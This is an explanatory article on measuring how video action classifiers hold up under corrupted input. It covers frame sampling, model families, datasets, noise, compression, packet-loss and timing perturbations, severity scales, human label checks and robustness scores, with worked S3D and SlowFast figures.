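# Robustness of video classifiers to perturbed input: how to test it and what the tests show

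## What a video classifier does and what its test score measures

A video classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a short clip and returns one label from a fixed list, usually the name of an action such as "riding a bike". Developers rank these models by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test videos that a model labels correctly. Two models with nearly the same clean accuracy can still differ widely on degraded footage. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, trained two models, S3D and SlowFast, on Mini Kinetics, a set of web videos in 200 action classes, and measured clean accuracies of 69.4% and 69.2%. They then added five strengths of shot noise, the grain a camera sensor produces in low light, to the test videos. Across the five strengths, S3D's accuracy averaged 50.8% and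 SlowFast's averaged 33.4%.

The clean scores did not predict this. S3D kept 73% of its clean accuracy and SlowFast kept 48%. But both models scored 54.9% under motion blur, and SlowFast scored slightly higher under simulated rain, so SlowFast is not more fragile in general. The loss depends on the combination of model and fault, so it has to be measured for each combination of interest.

### From clip to label

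A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, and few networks take that many. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives 16 or 32 as the usual number for networks that convolve over time. Software therefore has to pick frames first. Dense sampling takes them close together from one short stretch of the video. Uniform sampling spreads them over the whole length, for example by cutting the video into equal segments and taking one frame from each. The choice matters for robustness because a half-second freeze could fill almost all of a densely sampled 16-frame clip, but would affect about one frame of a uniformly sampled one.

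Preprocessing then resizes the frames and, for some models, computes extra input such as optical flow, which estimates how far and in what direction each pixel moved between two frames. *VICTOR* (2025), a paper on auditing video datasets for copyright, clearly describes these steps. The network then produces one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy, the usual form of clean accuracy, is the share of videos for which the predicted class matches the annotated label. With 400 equally common classes, random guessing would get 0.25%.

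A clip-level prediction rests on one such set of frames. For a video-level prediction, the tester runs the network on several clips from the same video, often on several crops of each, and averages the scores. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which introduced a large video model from Meta, used eight clips and three crops of each for every Kinetics video, or 24 passes through the network for one label. A working system can rarely run that many passes. The system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) makes a single pass every 30 frames and raises an alert if "fight" or "vandalism" scores above 0.5. Yi and colleagues tested at clip level, with 32 frames. Accuracies from different protocols are not comparable, even for the same model and the same videos.

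### The architecture families

Video classifiers differ mainly in how they handle time. Most build on the convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over an image to detect local patterns.

A two-stream network runs one convolutional network on colour frames and another on a stack of optical flow images, then combines their predictions. The original design averaged them. According to Zhu and colleagues, it was the first convolutional design to match the best hand-designed features on the UCF101 dataset, scoring 88.0% against 87.9%. SlowFast also has two pathways, but it is not a two-stream network in this sense because both pathways take colour frames, one at a low frame rate and the other at a high one.

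(Usage varies on this point. AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART-Vision*, count as two-stream any system that learns space and time through separate data paths, and Yi and colleagues describe SlowFast as a two-stream 3D network. A claim about "two-stream models" may therefore concern models that never use optical flow.)

A recurrent convolutional network extracts features from each frame by convolution and passes them, in order, to a unit, usually a long short-term memory (LSTM), that updates a memory state at every frame. Zhu and colleagues found that early versions did not clearly outperform plain two-stream networks. *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026) adds that these networks are hard to scale because they process video frame by frame, so the steps cannot run in parallel.

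A full 3D convolutional network treats the clip as a block with height, width and duration, and slides its filters through all three dimensions at once. C3D and I3D are the standard examples. I3D owed much of its success to starting with the weights of a trained image network, repeated along the time axis, so that it did not have to learn everything from video.

Factorised 3D convolution reduces computation by replacing each 3D filter with a filter over space followed by one over time. R(2+1)D does this throughout, and S3D does it in its later layers.

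A video transformer cuts the frames into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It then applies self-attention, which updates each token using information from the others, according to learned weights. A patch in the first frame can therefore directly affect how the network encodes a patch in the last. TimeSformer, the transformer used in most of the older robustness tests, applies attention over time and over space in separate steps.

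The opening comparison doesn't show that factorised convolution is better, because S3D and SlowFast also differ in their backbone, the image network on which each builds. S3D uses Inception-V1 and SlowFast uses ResNet-50.

### What the datasets demand

Most published scores come from a few datasets. HMDB51 (2011) has 6,849 clips, mainly from films, in 51 classes. UCF101 (2012) has 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 classes. Kinetics-400 (2017) has 400 classes, with about 240,000 ten-second clips for training and 20,000 for validation.

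In all three, the surroundings often reveal the action. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can answer "riding a bike" just by recognising a bicycle, and "cricket bowling" just by recognising the pitch. Models do take such shortcuts. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019) mapped the image regions that led to particular predictions on HMDB51 and UCF101, and in the errors it shows, those regions were on the scene rather than the people. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) gives the example of a model that labels someone playing football beside a pool as "swimming". How much this bias affects Kinetics is debatable. *Recent Progress in Appearance-based Action Recognition* (2020) attributes the bias in UCF101 and HMDB51 to their small size and argues that the size and diversity of Kinetics partly offset it.

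Something-Something v2 (SSv2) removes most of these cues. Its 220,847 videos show people handling everyday objects, and its 174 class names don't specify the object. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) lists some similar classes that are harder to tell apart, such as "Pushing something from left to right" and "Pushing something from right to left", or "Throwing something" and "Pretending to throw something". A single frame is seldom enough to distinguish such a pair. Diving48 contains 48 kinds of dive against similar backgrounds, so the sequence of movements distinguishes the classes. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) uses it as a test of fine-grained motion.

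*V-JEPA 2* shows how much this difference matters. The paper compared encoders (networks that turn frames into features) by freezing each one and training the same kind of small classifier on top. PE-core-G, an encoder that had learned from images and their captions, scored 88.5% on Kinetics-400, above the 86.6% of the one-billion-parameter V-JEPA 2 encoder. On SSv2, where movement decides the label, PE-core-G scored 55.4% and V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%. The encoders had different training data, which the paper gives as a reason to compare whole systems rather than methods. The gaps are smaller on Diving48, where DINOv2, another image encoder, scored 82.5% and V-JEPA 2 scored 90.1%. The small classifier received the features of every frame, so it could learn something about their sequence by itself.

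Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, studied the same problem without a video model. They had one AI model describe the frames in words and another reduce each description to a list of visible objects, then tested whether the list was enough to predict the label. For many videos in popular benchmarks, it was. They do not treat every such case as a defect. A piano is a sensible clue to "playing piano", but flowers predict "apply makeup" only because of how the videos were collected, so a model that relies on the flowers will fail when they are missing.

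The dataset limits which faults can noticeably lower a model's test score. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023) found that dropping, shuffling or reversing frames lowered accuracy only a little on UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics, but considerably on SSv2. A claim that a model "is robust to temporal faults" therefore means little without knowing which dataset was used to test it.

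### What a held-out test set estimates

Before training, developers set some videos aside and use them only for scoring. If those videos come from the same source as the training data, the score reliably estimates accuracy on further videos from that source, with the same websites, search terms, annotators and mix of classes. Mini Kinetics has roughly 10,000 test videos, so a score near 69% has a standard error of about half a point. The 0.2-point gap between S3D and SlowFast on clean video could easily be luck, but the 17.4-point gap under shot noise is too large to be.

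The score does not test whether the classifier depends on features that the training and test videos share. The developers of the surveillance system mentioned above divided 2,538 videos into 2,097 for training and 441 for validation, and made sure that no video was in both sets, which is good practice. But dividing videos by file does not by itself prevent footage from the same camera, street or compression setting from appearing in both sets, and it cannot show how the classifier would perform on footage from a camera that contributed none. Schiappa and colleagues criticize action recognition research more generally for mostly training and testing models on benchmarks with little or no distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Data that differ in this way are called out-of-distribution.

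A test score also doesn't show which cues a model relies on. Suppose one model recognises cricket by the bowler's arm and another by the grass. If every cricket video in the test set has both, the two models get the same score. Telling them apart requires videos with one cue but not the other, which a test set from the same source as the training data seldom contains.

### Corruptions, natural shifts and adversarial perturbations

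A perturbation is a defined change to the input video that should leave its correct label unchanged. A corruption is a perturbation that imitates a common problem caused by recording, weather, compression or transmission, such as sensor noise, fog or lost data packets. The tester uses a program to apply the corruption to labeled videos. The clean and corrupted versions of each video differ only in the corruption, so any change in accuracy is due to it.

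Natural shifts are differences found in real footage, such as a new place, viewpoint or actor. Schiappa and colleagues collected 4,708 such clips for 47 of the UCF101 classes and called the set UCF101-DS. Its variations include unusual lighting, scenery, actors and visual styles. Such footage is closer to what a deployed model will meet, but the results are harder to interpret, because a clip from a new place has no unaltered version to compare it with and may differ from the training videos in several ways at once. A test with synthetic corruptions is not a reliable substitute, since Yi and colleagues cite work on images in which robustness to such corruptions did not carry over to other, naturally arising shifts. Schiappa and colleagues also use "real-world distribution shifts" for changes they produced by program, so the term alone does not show whether a test used new footage or edited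 existing clips.

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation to make a particular model fail, and the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Such perturbations test the worst case an attacker could cause. No attacker causes fog or bad compression, so Yi and colleagues define corruption robustness as a model's average performance over the corruptions it is likely to encounter.

### Which models are in use

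Transformers rank highest on clean accuracy. *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (2026) lists VideoPrism, InternVideo2 and V-JEPA 2 among the models with the best results on Kinetics-400 and SSv2. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) report a clean accuracy of 77.7% on SSv2 for V-JEPA 2's successor in *V-JEPA 2.1*.

Older designs are still used outside the rankings. The surveillance system above runs SlowFast. *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (2025) compared SlowFast, its one-pathway version SlowOnly, and X3D-M, a light 3D convolutional network, on footage of drivers. *PDNet* (2026) builds on X3D-M to recognise the activities of assembly workers in real time. *Resource-Efficient RGB-Only Action Recognition for Edge Deployment* (2026) presents a compact relative of X3D for assistive monitoring,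 but reports that the model is not yet reliable enough for real use.

*CoDAT* (2026) argues that 3D convolutional networks are too heavy for edge devices, the small computers that sit beside a camera. That is a fair objection to the large networks, but the X3D version that Schiappa and colleagues tested needs only about 5 billion arithmetic operations per input. TimeSformer needs 196 billion, which may be more than a computer in a factory or a car can handle.

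The other two families are now used mostly in hybrids. *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026) feeds colour frames and optical flow to a transformer. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) encodes each frame with a transformer and carries a memory state from one frame to the next. *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models* (2026) describes recurrent video models as generally performing worse than transformers, with the recurrent masked autoencoder as an exception.

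Robustness results for the older model families still matter, although they don't show the best accuracy now available. Small convolutional models run on the kind of equipment that produces noisy, shaky and heavily compressed video. A weakness that comes from optical flow or a memory state may well reappear in a new model that uses the same component, so it is worth testing for rather than assuming.

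## Choosing the perturbations and their severity levels

For a classifier that receives video from a fixed street camera over a poor network, a tester can build the list of perturbations by following the picture from the street to the model. Rain and fog dim the scene, and drops may sit on the lens. At night the sensor adds noise. Wind shakes the pole that holds the camera. The camera compresses the video, the network loses or delays part of it, and the receiving software hides the gaps or repeats the last frame. The tester can leave out zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object, because this camera is fixed.

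Severity levels should be based on measurements where they exist. Chang and Fu (2022), in *Lost in Transmission*, simulated four network links with settings from Pantheon, a networking benchmark calibrated to the measured behaviour of real links. The worst, a Wi-Fi link from Nepal to a data centre in India, lost 4.77% of packets and carried 0.57 megabits per second. A mobile link from Mexico to California lost no packets but carried only 2.64 megabits per second. On the Nepal link, one model's accuracy on Kinetics-400 fell from 69.4% to 23.4%. A wired link within India, at 100 megabits per second, barely changed the videos. Because poor networks differ in these ways, a test should specify both packet loss and bit rate. The operator of a street camera could log packet loss, bit rate and frame rate for a few weeks, then set a middle severity level to match an ordinary bad hour and the top level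 to match the worst hour.

### How to generate each kind of perturbation

The simplest perturbations change pixel values. Schiappa and colleagues use four kinds of noise. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel. Shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light, and speckle noise both grow with pixel brightness. Impulse noise replaces a share of the pixels, usually with black or white. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, over a disk for defocus or along a line for motion. Fog adds a pale haze over the frame. Lowering contrast moves every pixel towards the frame's mean brightness: new value = mean + c × (old value − mean). With c = 0.05, two greys that were 100 steps apart end up 5 steps apart.

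The tester creates compression faults with a codec, the software that encodes and decodes video. H.264, a very common codec, can be set to keep either quality or file size steady. A constant rate factor (CRF) sets the quality. A higher CRF discards more detail, and the file size varies with the scene. An average bit rate (ABR) sets the file size, so footage of a busy street has lower picture quality than footage of an empty one. ABR more closely matches a camera on a low-bandwidth connection. To create transmission faults, the tester damages the encoded data by altering some of it (bit errors) or removing whole pieces (packet loss).

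This damage spreads from frame to frame. H.264 stores a few complete frames, called keyframes, and records the others as differences from earlier frames. If a keyframe arrives damaged, the decoder adds correct differences to a wrong picture, so blocks and colour smears drift along with the movement until the next keyframe. If keyframes come every two seconds at 30 frames per second, one lost packet can spoil 60 frames. Keyframes are also more likely to be damaged than other frames because they are larger and need more packets. If a keyframe fills 40 packets and the network loses 1% of packets at random, the chance that it arrives damaged is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At the Nepal link's 4.77% loss rate, the chance is about 86%. JPEG compression can't reproduce the spread of damage between frames because it compresses each frame separately.

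The result also depends on the equipment. Chang and Fu streamed their videos over UDP, which doesn't resend lost packets. TCP does, so if a camera used it, the same bad link would cause delays and a frozen picture. Low bandwidth mostly cut off the ends of videos in Chang and Fu's simulation, but a camera that adapts its bit rate would send a poorer picture instead.

Timing perturbations change which frames appear and when, but leave the frames themselves intact. Lowering the frame rate skips frames. Freezing repeats the previous frame at random moments, as a buffering stream does. Schiappa and colleagues also use "jumbling", which shuffles the frames within each short segment, and "box jumbling", which keeps the segments intact but shuffles their order. Reversal plays the video backwards. Street cameras don't do this, so reversal and most shuffling should be used to test whether a model uses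 the order of frames, not to estimate its accuracy on the street.

For camera motion, Schiappa and colleagues rotate every frame by the same angle, as if the camera were crooked, or rotate each frame by its own random angle. They imitate shaking by cropping each frame from 256 to 224 pixels at a random position. A camera on a pole in the wind moves more smoothly, so independent random positions are probably harsher than real shaking of the same size. A tester who has footage from a swaying camera could instead move the crop along that camera's path.

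### Two benchmark designs

Two families of ready-made benchmarks draw on these perturbations in different proportions.

| | Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C | Kinetics400-P, SSv2-P, UCF101-P and HMDB51-P |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by | Yi and colleagues | Schiappa and colleagues |
| Source videos | Subsets of Kinetics and SSv2 | Full evaluation sets of all four datasets |
| Size | 12 types × 5 levels = 60 altered copies | 18 types × 5 levels = 90 altered copies |
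| Pixel changes | Include shot noise, motion blur, rain and fog | Four kinds of noise, three of blur |
| Compression and transmission | H.264 at set quality or bit rate, bit errors, packet loss | JPEG, MPEG-1, MPEG-2 |
| Timing | Frame rate | Frame skipping, freezing, jumbling, box jumbling, reversal |
| Camera motion | No separate group | Fixed rotation, random rotation, translation |

The "90 perturbations" of the second family count every severity level separately, so the comparable number is 60, not 12. SSv2-P alone has 2,229,930 videos, 90 versions of each of SSv2's 24,777 validation videos. Schiappa and colleagues saved the altered videos so that every model would get the same ones. For jumbling and freezing, they saved only lists of frame numbers and applied them when loading each video, which takes far less storage.

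For the street camera, Yi and colleagues' design is the better starting point because it covers H.264 and lost packets. MPEG-1 and MPEG-2 are older codecs that few new cameras use. *RobustFormer* (2026) also includes packet loss among its types of noise, along with missing samples and tampering. Tampering is deliberate, so it fits a security test better than a test of ordinary faults.

The larger family is more useful for finding out what a model relies on because it includes five types of timing perturbation. These make up 25 of the 90 perturbations, and they raise the overall average because they lower accuracy only slightly on Kinetics. A model's average on Kinetics400-P therefore can't be compared with its average on Mini Kinetics-C.

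### What a severity level means

A severity level is a fixed step in the strength of a perturbation, usually from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). The number means little without the setting behind it. In *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), Yi, Shi and colleagues describe 24 corruptions and give numerical settings for 20 of them. For the other four (fog, frost, snow and spatter), they say only that the effect gets stronger with each level. They are a different team from the one that made Mini Kinetics-C, and they tested programs that estimate optical flow, not classifiers. The scales below carry over to classification, although a tester may need to adjust them for resolution.

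| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 constant rate factor | 23 | 30 | 37 | 44 | 51 |
| H.264 average bit rate (megabits per second) | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 3.125 | 1.5625 |
| Shot noise, constant c | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Contrast, factor c | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Impulse noise, share of pixels replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |

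A CRF of 23 is the default of x264, a widely used H.264 encoder, so level 1 is ordinary compression. At 51, the top of the usual range, the encoder discards most fine detail. The scale in the first version of the Mini Kinetics-C paper starts at 27, so "level 1 compression" isn't the same test in both. The bit rates halve at each step, but even the lowest is nearly three times what the Nepal link could carry, so a tester with a link that slow would have to extend the scale. The packet loss scale of Mini Kinetics-C runs from 1% to 6%, which includes the Nepal link's 4.77%.

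To add shot noise to a pixel with brightness I, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean I × c and divides it by c. The average brightness stays at I, and the standard deviation is √(I/c). For a mid-grey pixel (I = 0.5), the standard deviation is 0.09 at level 1 and 0.41 at level 5, before the program clips values outside the range. The constant c behaves like the number of photons a pixel collects at full brightness, so the small c at level 5 corresponds to a very dark scene.

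Each severity level should also degrade the video more than the one before. Yi, Shi and colleagues checked this for the four scales they had chosen themselves, including both H.264 scales. They took ten pairs of frames and measured how the image changed from level to level on PSNR and SSIM, two standard measures of image quality, and on the change in the difference between neighbouring frames. With four steps and three scores, each scale had 12 comparisons, and all 12 went in the expected direction on each of the four scales. The 20 scales they had adopted from earlier work did slightly worse, most with 9 to 12 comparisons in the expected direction, so even a well-established scale can have a step that doesn't measurably degrade the picture further.

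The check works only within one corruption, so it doesn't ensure that level 3 fog is as damaging as level 3 noise, and Yi, Shi and colleagues don't claim that it does. If a model does better under fog than under noise at the same level, the fog test may have been easier.

A written description isn't always enough to reproduce a severity scale. The main paper by Schiappa and colleagues bases shot noise on the Poisson distribution, but the supplement describes it in the same words as impulse noise, as a growing share of replaced pixels. In such cases, readers have to check the published code. Some scales also run in directions that look odd at first. As severity increases, the segments in jumbling grow from 4 frames to 64, because frames can move further from their place in a larger segment. In box jumbling they shrink from 64 frames to 4, because smaller pieces break up the action more.

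### Noise that stays fixed and noise that changes

A program that adds noise to a clip can draw a new pattern for every frame or use one pattern throughout. A single frame looks equally noisy either way. But if a network in effect averages 16 frames of a motionless scene, independent noise falls to a quarter of its original strength (1/√16), while a fixed pattern stays at full strength. A program that estimates optical flow may treat independent noise as random movement and a fixed pattern as a stationary object in front of the scene.

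This choice is also disputed in research on matching videos with written descriptions. In *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) criticise existing robustness benchmarks for mostly applying image corruptions frame by frame, which misses how faults develop over time. They single out a 2022 benchmark for the matching task.

The criticism fits the action benchmarks only in part. Both families include perturbations that can't be applied to one frame alone, such as packet loss, freezing and shuffling. But eight of the 18 types in the larger family (the four noises, the three blurs and JPEG) are image corruptions. Zhang and colleagues offer some more realistic versions. Their motion blur is stronger where things move faster, as it would be in a real recording. They also cover the main object and keep it covered as it moves, using one AI model to describe the video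 and another to find and track the object named in the description.

Their treatment of noise is less convincing. They apply the same noise pattern to every frame of a video and present this as the difference between their noise and image corruptions applied to each frame independently. A fixed pattern suits dirt on a lens or a faulty pixel. But shot noise differs in every frame, so the older frame-by-frame method is more realistic for a dark street. Snow needs something in between, and Yi, Shi and colleagues draw new flakes for each frame but keep them moving in the same direction.

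Rotation tests by Schiappa and colleagues suggest that this choice can matter a lot. On SSv2-P, SlowFast kept 76% of its clean accuracy when every frame was tilted by the same angle and 10% when each frame had its own angle. TimeSformer kept 71% and 73%, respectively. The two tests may not use matching angles, so the comparison isn't exact, but a mismatch would have to be large to explain SlowFast's result by itself. When the physical cause doesn't determine which version to use, it is worth running both.

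### Before or after resizing and frame sampling

Real sensor noise enters at the camera's full resolution, before software shrinks the picture. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise. Reducing a frame from 720 pixels high to 256 combines about eight pixels into one and cuts independent noise by a factor of about 2.8. Shot noise at level 5 then drops from 0.41 to about 0.15, roughly the same as level 2 noise added after resizing. The same severity level can therefore be much harder or easier depending on whether the tester adds the noise before or after resizing. Shrinking also weakens blur, since a radius of 10 pixels in the large frame becomes less than 4 in the small one.

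Frame sampling has a similar effect on timing. In the tests of Schiappa and colleagues, SlowFast takes 32 frames spaced 2 apart and TimeSformer takes 8 frames spaced 32 apart. If the tester jumbles the source video in segments of 4 frames, SlowFast has two frames in each segment, and they can swap places. TimeSformer has at most one frame per segment until the segments reach 64 frames at level 5, so jumbling can't change the order of its frames at levels 1 to 4. Shuffling after sampling would disrupt both models equally, but it would no longer imitate a fault in the stream. The right choice depends on whether the tester wants to compare whole systems or their use of frame order.

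Even two harmless-looking steps can leave a clip too short if they are applied in the wrong order. The documentation of Meerkat, a software library with tools for corrupting video, recommends lowering the frame rate before cutting a clip to length. Keeping every second frame and then taking 32 gives a clip that spans 64 source frames. Taking 32 frames first and then keeping every second one leaves only 16.

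For the street camera, it is safest to simulate each step in the order it occurs in real use, with weather and noise first, followed by compression, packet loss, decoding, frame sampling and resizing. Compression has to come before sampling because a codec predicts each frame from its neighbours, and frames sampled a second apart were not neighbours in the original video. This order also allows tests of combinations that will occur on a rainy night, such as noise plus a low bit rate.

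The videos may be damaged before any perturbation is applied. Chang and Fu looked through a random sample of 400 Kinetics-400 videos and found some that appeared to have transmission damage.

### Whether the label survives

A fall in accuracy counts against a model only if the original label is still correct. Reversing an SSv2 clip often makes its label wrong. A clip of "opening something" played backwards shows something closing. A push from left to right becomes an object moving from right to left with the hand in front of it, which looks like a pull. SSv2 has classes for closing and pulling, so a model that labels the reversed clip correctly is marked wrong.

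The scores of Schiappa and colleagues show how large the effect could be. Their reversal test also skips frames, so their test of skipping alone works as a control. On SSv2-P, X3D kept 88% of its clean accuracy when frames were skipped and 26% when they were also reversed. TimeSformer kept 98% and 46%. Some of the extra loss, perhaps most of it, is correct behaviour, but scores against the original labels can't show how much. A model that ignored the order of frames would do equally well in both tests and would appear the most robust.

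A reversal test is fairer if the tester first sorts the classes by how they look backwards. Some actions turn into another class, as opening turns into closing, and the tester can give the reversed clip that class's label. Others look much the same in both directions and can keep their labels. The tester should drop classes that have no sensible label in reverse, such as tearing something in two.

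Shuffling can also make a clip fit a different label. Under timing perturbations, SlowFast's most frequent wrong answer on SSv2-P was "Hitting something with something". Schiappa and colleagues suggest that when the frames are out of order, one object may appear to strike the other at random moments. If people see the same thing, the answer isn't entirely wrong. Rotation can interfere with labels that mention direction, since a quarter turn makes a sideways movement vertical.

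Other perturbations destroy the evidence of the original action without making the clip show a different one. On the simulated Nepal link, the median SSv2 video shrank from 4.17 seconds to 0.08. That leaves a few frames at most, too few for anyone to tell a push from a pull. Chang and Fu scored only the videos that were still readable after streaming, so their accuracy figures leave out the worst damage. For a street alarm, an unreadable clip is a missed event, so the operator needs to know how often clips become unreadable. The tester should report that rate separately, because it doesn't measure the classifier.

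### Checking labels with human viewers

Yi and colleagues state that people can still recognise the actions at level 5 of their corruptions, but they give no method or figures. Anyone who uses their levels on other videos, or sets new ones, should check that the actions are still recognisable. This takes little work because it is the only question to answer, and the answer is most doubtful at the highest levels.

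A workable check starts with about 100 videos per perturbation at level 5, plus extra examples from classes that depend on direction, small objects or brief movements. Different viewers see the altered and original versions of a video, because anyone who has seen the original will recognise the action from memory. Viewers choose from a short list that contains the official label, a few similar classes and, for timing perturbations, the reverse action. The list also needs "something else" and "can't tell", because viewers who are forced to guess will sometimes be right. Three viewers per video are enough to take a majority.

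Viewers need to label the original videos as well as the altered ones, because dataset labels contain mistakes and some SSv2 classes are hard for anyone to separate. If viewers agree with the label on 92% of the originals and 90% of the foggy versions, fog has done little harm to the labels. If agreement on the foggy versions falls to 60%, part of any model's drop in accuracy comes from videos in which people can no longer recognize the labelled action. With 100 videos and 90% agreement, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a sample of this size can reveal only large problems. Halving that error takes about 400 videos. The tester should set the acceptable drop in agreement before seeing the models' scores.

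If viewers agree that a perturbed video shows a different class, the tester can use that class as the video's new label. If most say that they can't tell, the level is too strong for the video's original class, and the tester should lower it or leave the class out. A level may be too strong for some classes but not others. Heavy blur, for example, might hide whether someone is texting or holding a wallet but leave running easy to recognize.

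Viewers should first judge the whole altered video, since the perturbation is supposed to leave the action recognisable there. But a model may get only 8 or 16 frames of it. Showing those frames to another group of viewers, at the model's resolution, can explain some failures. If people recognise the action in the full video but not in the sampled frames, the evidence was lost in sampling, and a model that sampled more densely might have classified the video correctly.

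## Running the sweep and scoring it

Once viewers have confirmed that people can still recognise the actions, the tester can run the perturbation sweep, which tests one trained model on every chosen perturbation at every severity level. For Mini Kinetics-C, that means 61 runs (12 corruptions at 5 levels, plus the clean videos) over roughly 10,000 videos, or about 610,000 passes through the network at one clip per video. The larger sweep on SSv2 in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* took about 850 hours of computing on A100 processors.

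### The order of the steps

The tester starts by fixing everything that could differ between runs: the model's weights, the image size, the number of clips and crops per video, and the choice of frames. The choice of frames is easy to overlook. Yi and colleagues pick the first frame at random from the opening segment of each video and take the rest at a fixed spacing. If the clean and noisy runs start at different frames, some predictions will change for reasons unrelated to the noise. To avoid this, the tester can save each clip's starting frame and reuse it in every run.

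The tester next measures clean accuracy on exactly the videos that the sweep will use. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* also tested its encoders on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint. Clean accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower on a class-balanced subset of 1,653 clips than on all 2,022 test clips. One encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, scored 81.45% on the full set. If a tester divided its subset scores by that figure, the encoder would seem to have lost about 9% of its accuracy before any frame was altered. The paper avoids this by using the subset's own clean accuracy. Likewise, if packet loss makes 300 videos unreadable and the tester leaves them out of the perturbed score, the clean score has to exclude them too.

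The tester then runs every perturbation at every level with fixed random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws, so the same seed gives every model the same grains of noise and the same lost packets. Deriving the seed from the video's name, the perturbation and the level keeps the draws from depending on the order in which the computer processes the videos. An extra run with the strength of each perturbation set to zero is also worthwhile. If its accuracy differs from the clean accuracy, the test software is changing the videos in some unintended way, for example by compressing them a second time.

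The tester should plot accuracy against severity for each perturbation before averaging anything. Suppose one model scores 60%, 56%, 52%, 48% and 44% at levels 1 to 5, and another scores 68%, 67%, 65%, 45% and 15%. Both average 52%, but the second is the better choice for an operator whose footage is usually at level 2 and the worse choice for one who often sees level 5.

### From 60 accuracies to one score

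Yi and colleagues average accuracy over the five levels of each corruption, then average the results over the 12 corruptions. They call this mean performance under corruption, or mPC. It is also known as mean corrupted accuracy. They rank models by mPC, but to allow for differences in clip length and sampling, they also divide it by clean accuracy:

rPC = mPC / A_clean

Schiappa and colleagues start from the drop in accuracy instead. With accuracies in percent, they define two scores for each perturbation and level:

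absolute robustness = 1 − (A_clean − A_pert) / 100

relative robustness = 1 − (A_clean − A_pert) / A_clean

Dividing out the bracket in the second formula gives 1 − 1 + A_pert/A_clean, which equals A_pert/A_clean. The denominator is the same for every perturbation, so the average of these ratios equals the average perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is rPC.

*Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues, 2021) uses a "robustness ratio", which divides a model's accuracy on a new kind of video by its best accuracy on held-out videos of the kind it was trained on. All three names refer to the same measure, the retained share, which is the fraction of its clean accuracy that a model keeps.

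Schiappa and colleagues' two scores can be checked for misprints by calculating the clean accuracy from them, which equals (1 − absolute) / (1 − relative). For X3D on SSv2-P, the published noise scores of 0.80 (absolute) and 0.67 (relative) imply a clean accuracy of about 61%, but the blur scores of 0.90 and 0.67 imply about 30%. The model had only one clean accuracy and rounding can't explain the difference, so at least one of the entries is probably wrong.

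### S3D and SlowFast in full

Yi and colleagues' results for S3D and SlowFast on Mini Kinetics-C illustrate the calculation. Each figure below, except the clean accuracy, is already an average over five severity levels.

| Accuracy (%) | S3D | SlowFast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.4 | 69.2 | 0.2 |
| Shot noise | 50.8 | 33.4 | 17.4 |
| Rain | 51.5 | 51.7 | −0.2 |
| Fog | 47.6 | 40.7 | 6.9 |
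| Contrast | 46.4 | 46.5 | −0.1 |
| Brightness | 62.0 | 61.2 | 0.8 |
| Saturation | 56.8 | 54.1 | 2.7 |
| Motion blur | 54.9 | 54.9 | 0.0 |
| Frame rate | 68.3 | 68.5 | −0.2 |
| Compression at a set bit rate | 62.8 | 63.1 | −0.3 |
| Compression at a set quality | 59.1 | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| Bit errors | 59.9 | 56.7 | 3.2 |
| Packet loss | 62.9 | 62.2 | 0.7 |

S3D's 12 corrupted accuracies add up to 683.0, and dividing by 12 gives an mPC of 56.9%. SlowFast's add up to 652.1, for an mPC of 54.3%. The retained share is 56.9/69.4 = 82.0% for S3D and 54.3/69.2 = 78.5% for SlowFast. Absolute robustness is 1 − 12.5/100 = 0.875 for S3D and 1 − 14.9/100 = 0.851 for SlowFast.

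S3D is ahead on every score, mostly because of shot noise, which accounts for 17.4 of the 30.9 points that separate the two totals. Without shot noise, the averages are 57.5% and 56.2%, and the gap falls from 2.6 points to 1.2. Removing fog as well reduces the gap to 0.7. These results give little reason to prefer either model for a well-lit indoor camera.

The plain average gives all 12 corruptions equal weight, regardless of how often each occurs in practice. An operator who has logged those frequencies can use them as weights instead.

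### Where these scores mislead

Absolute robustness favors models with low accuracy on clean videos, because they have fewer points to lose. A model whose accuracy falls from 20% to 10% scores 1 − 10/100 = 0.90. A model that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.80, although it kept three quarters of its accuracy and the first model kept half. The first model would also score 0.80 if it got every perturbed video wrong.

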